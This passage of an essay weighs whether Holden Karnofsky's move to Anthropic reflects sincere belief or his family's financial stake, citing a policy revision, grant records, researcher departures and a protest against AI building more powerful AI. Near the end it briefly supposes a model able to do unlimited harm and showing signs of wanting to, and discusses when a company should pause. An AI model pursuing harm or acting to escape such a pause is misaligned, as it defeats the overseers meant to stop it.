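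The other reading is that he believed what he wrote and went where he thought he could do the most good. The dates support this for the thesis itself, since he made AI a priority in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The argument for having influence inside a leading company also predates Anthropic, going back to the 2017 OpenAI grant. But his housemate Dario Amodei was at OpenAI then, so Karnofsky has never had to judge that argument without someone close to him at the company.

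Both readings may be partly right, and Karnofsky's sincerity can't settle the matter. Ofer had warned in 2023 that conflicts of interest work mostly through bias and self-deception, and that companies could easily end up regulating themselves in ways designed to look helpful and keep governments away. We would expect Karnofsky to join Anthropic under either reading, so the move is very little evidence for one over the other.

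Choices on which the two readings differ would be better evidence. In 2024 Karnofsky believed that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of his wife's shares. The expensive protections against weapons misuse fit that description, but Version 3 does not, because it removed a rule that he said might have stopped the company for years. His reasons for Version 3 may still be right, but it is the choice that most clearly matches his family's interest.

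Open Philanthropy's records from 2021 to 2023 would also help. They could show whether Karnofsky took part in decisions on grants that affected Anthropic, and whether proposals that would have worked against Anthropic's interests did worse than similar ones aimed at OpenAI or Google.

People with the same beliefs but without Karnofsky's family ties made different choices. Carlsmith joined Anthropic, but Cotra went to METR, which evaluates the companies from outside. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026. On the day of the listing, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".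 So the thesis doesn't lead everyone to Anthropic, but it led at least one person there who wasn't married to a founder. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, though, so he is not a very independent case.

The most useful test would be what Karnofsky does next. In the 2025 interview, which a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, he said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve politically, and he didn't think anyone could settle the answer in advance. But he has a private document describing when he thinks a company should pause alone, and has said he may make a version public. If he did so before those circumstances arose, outsiders could check whether he kept to it when stopping would cost his family a fortune.
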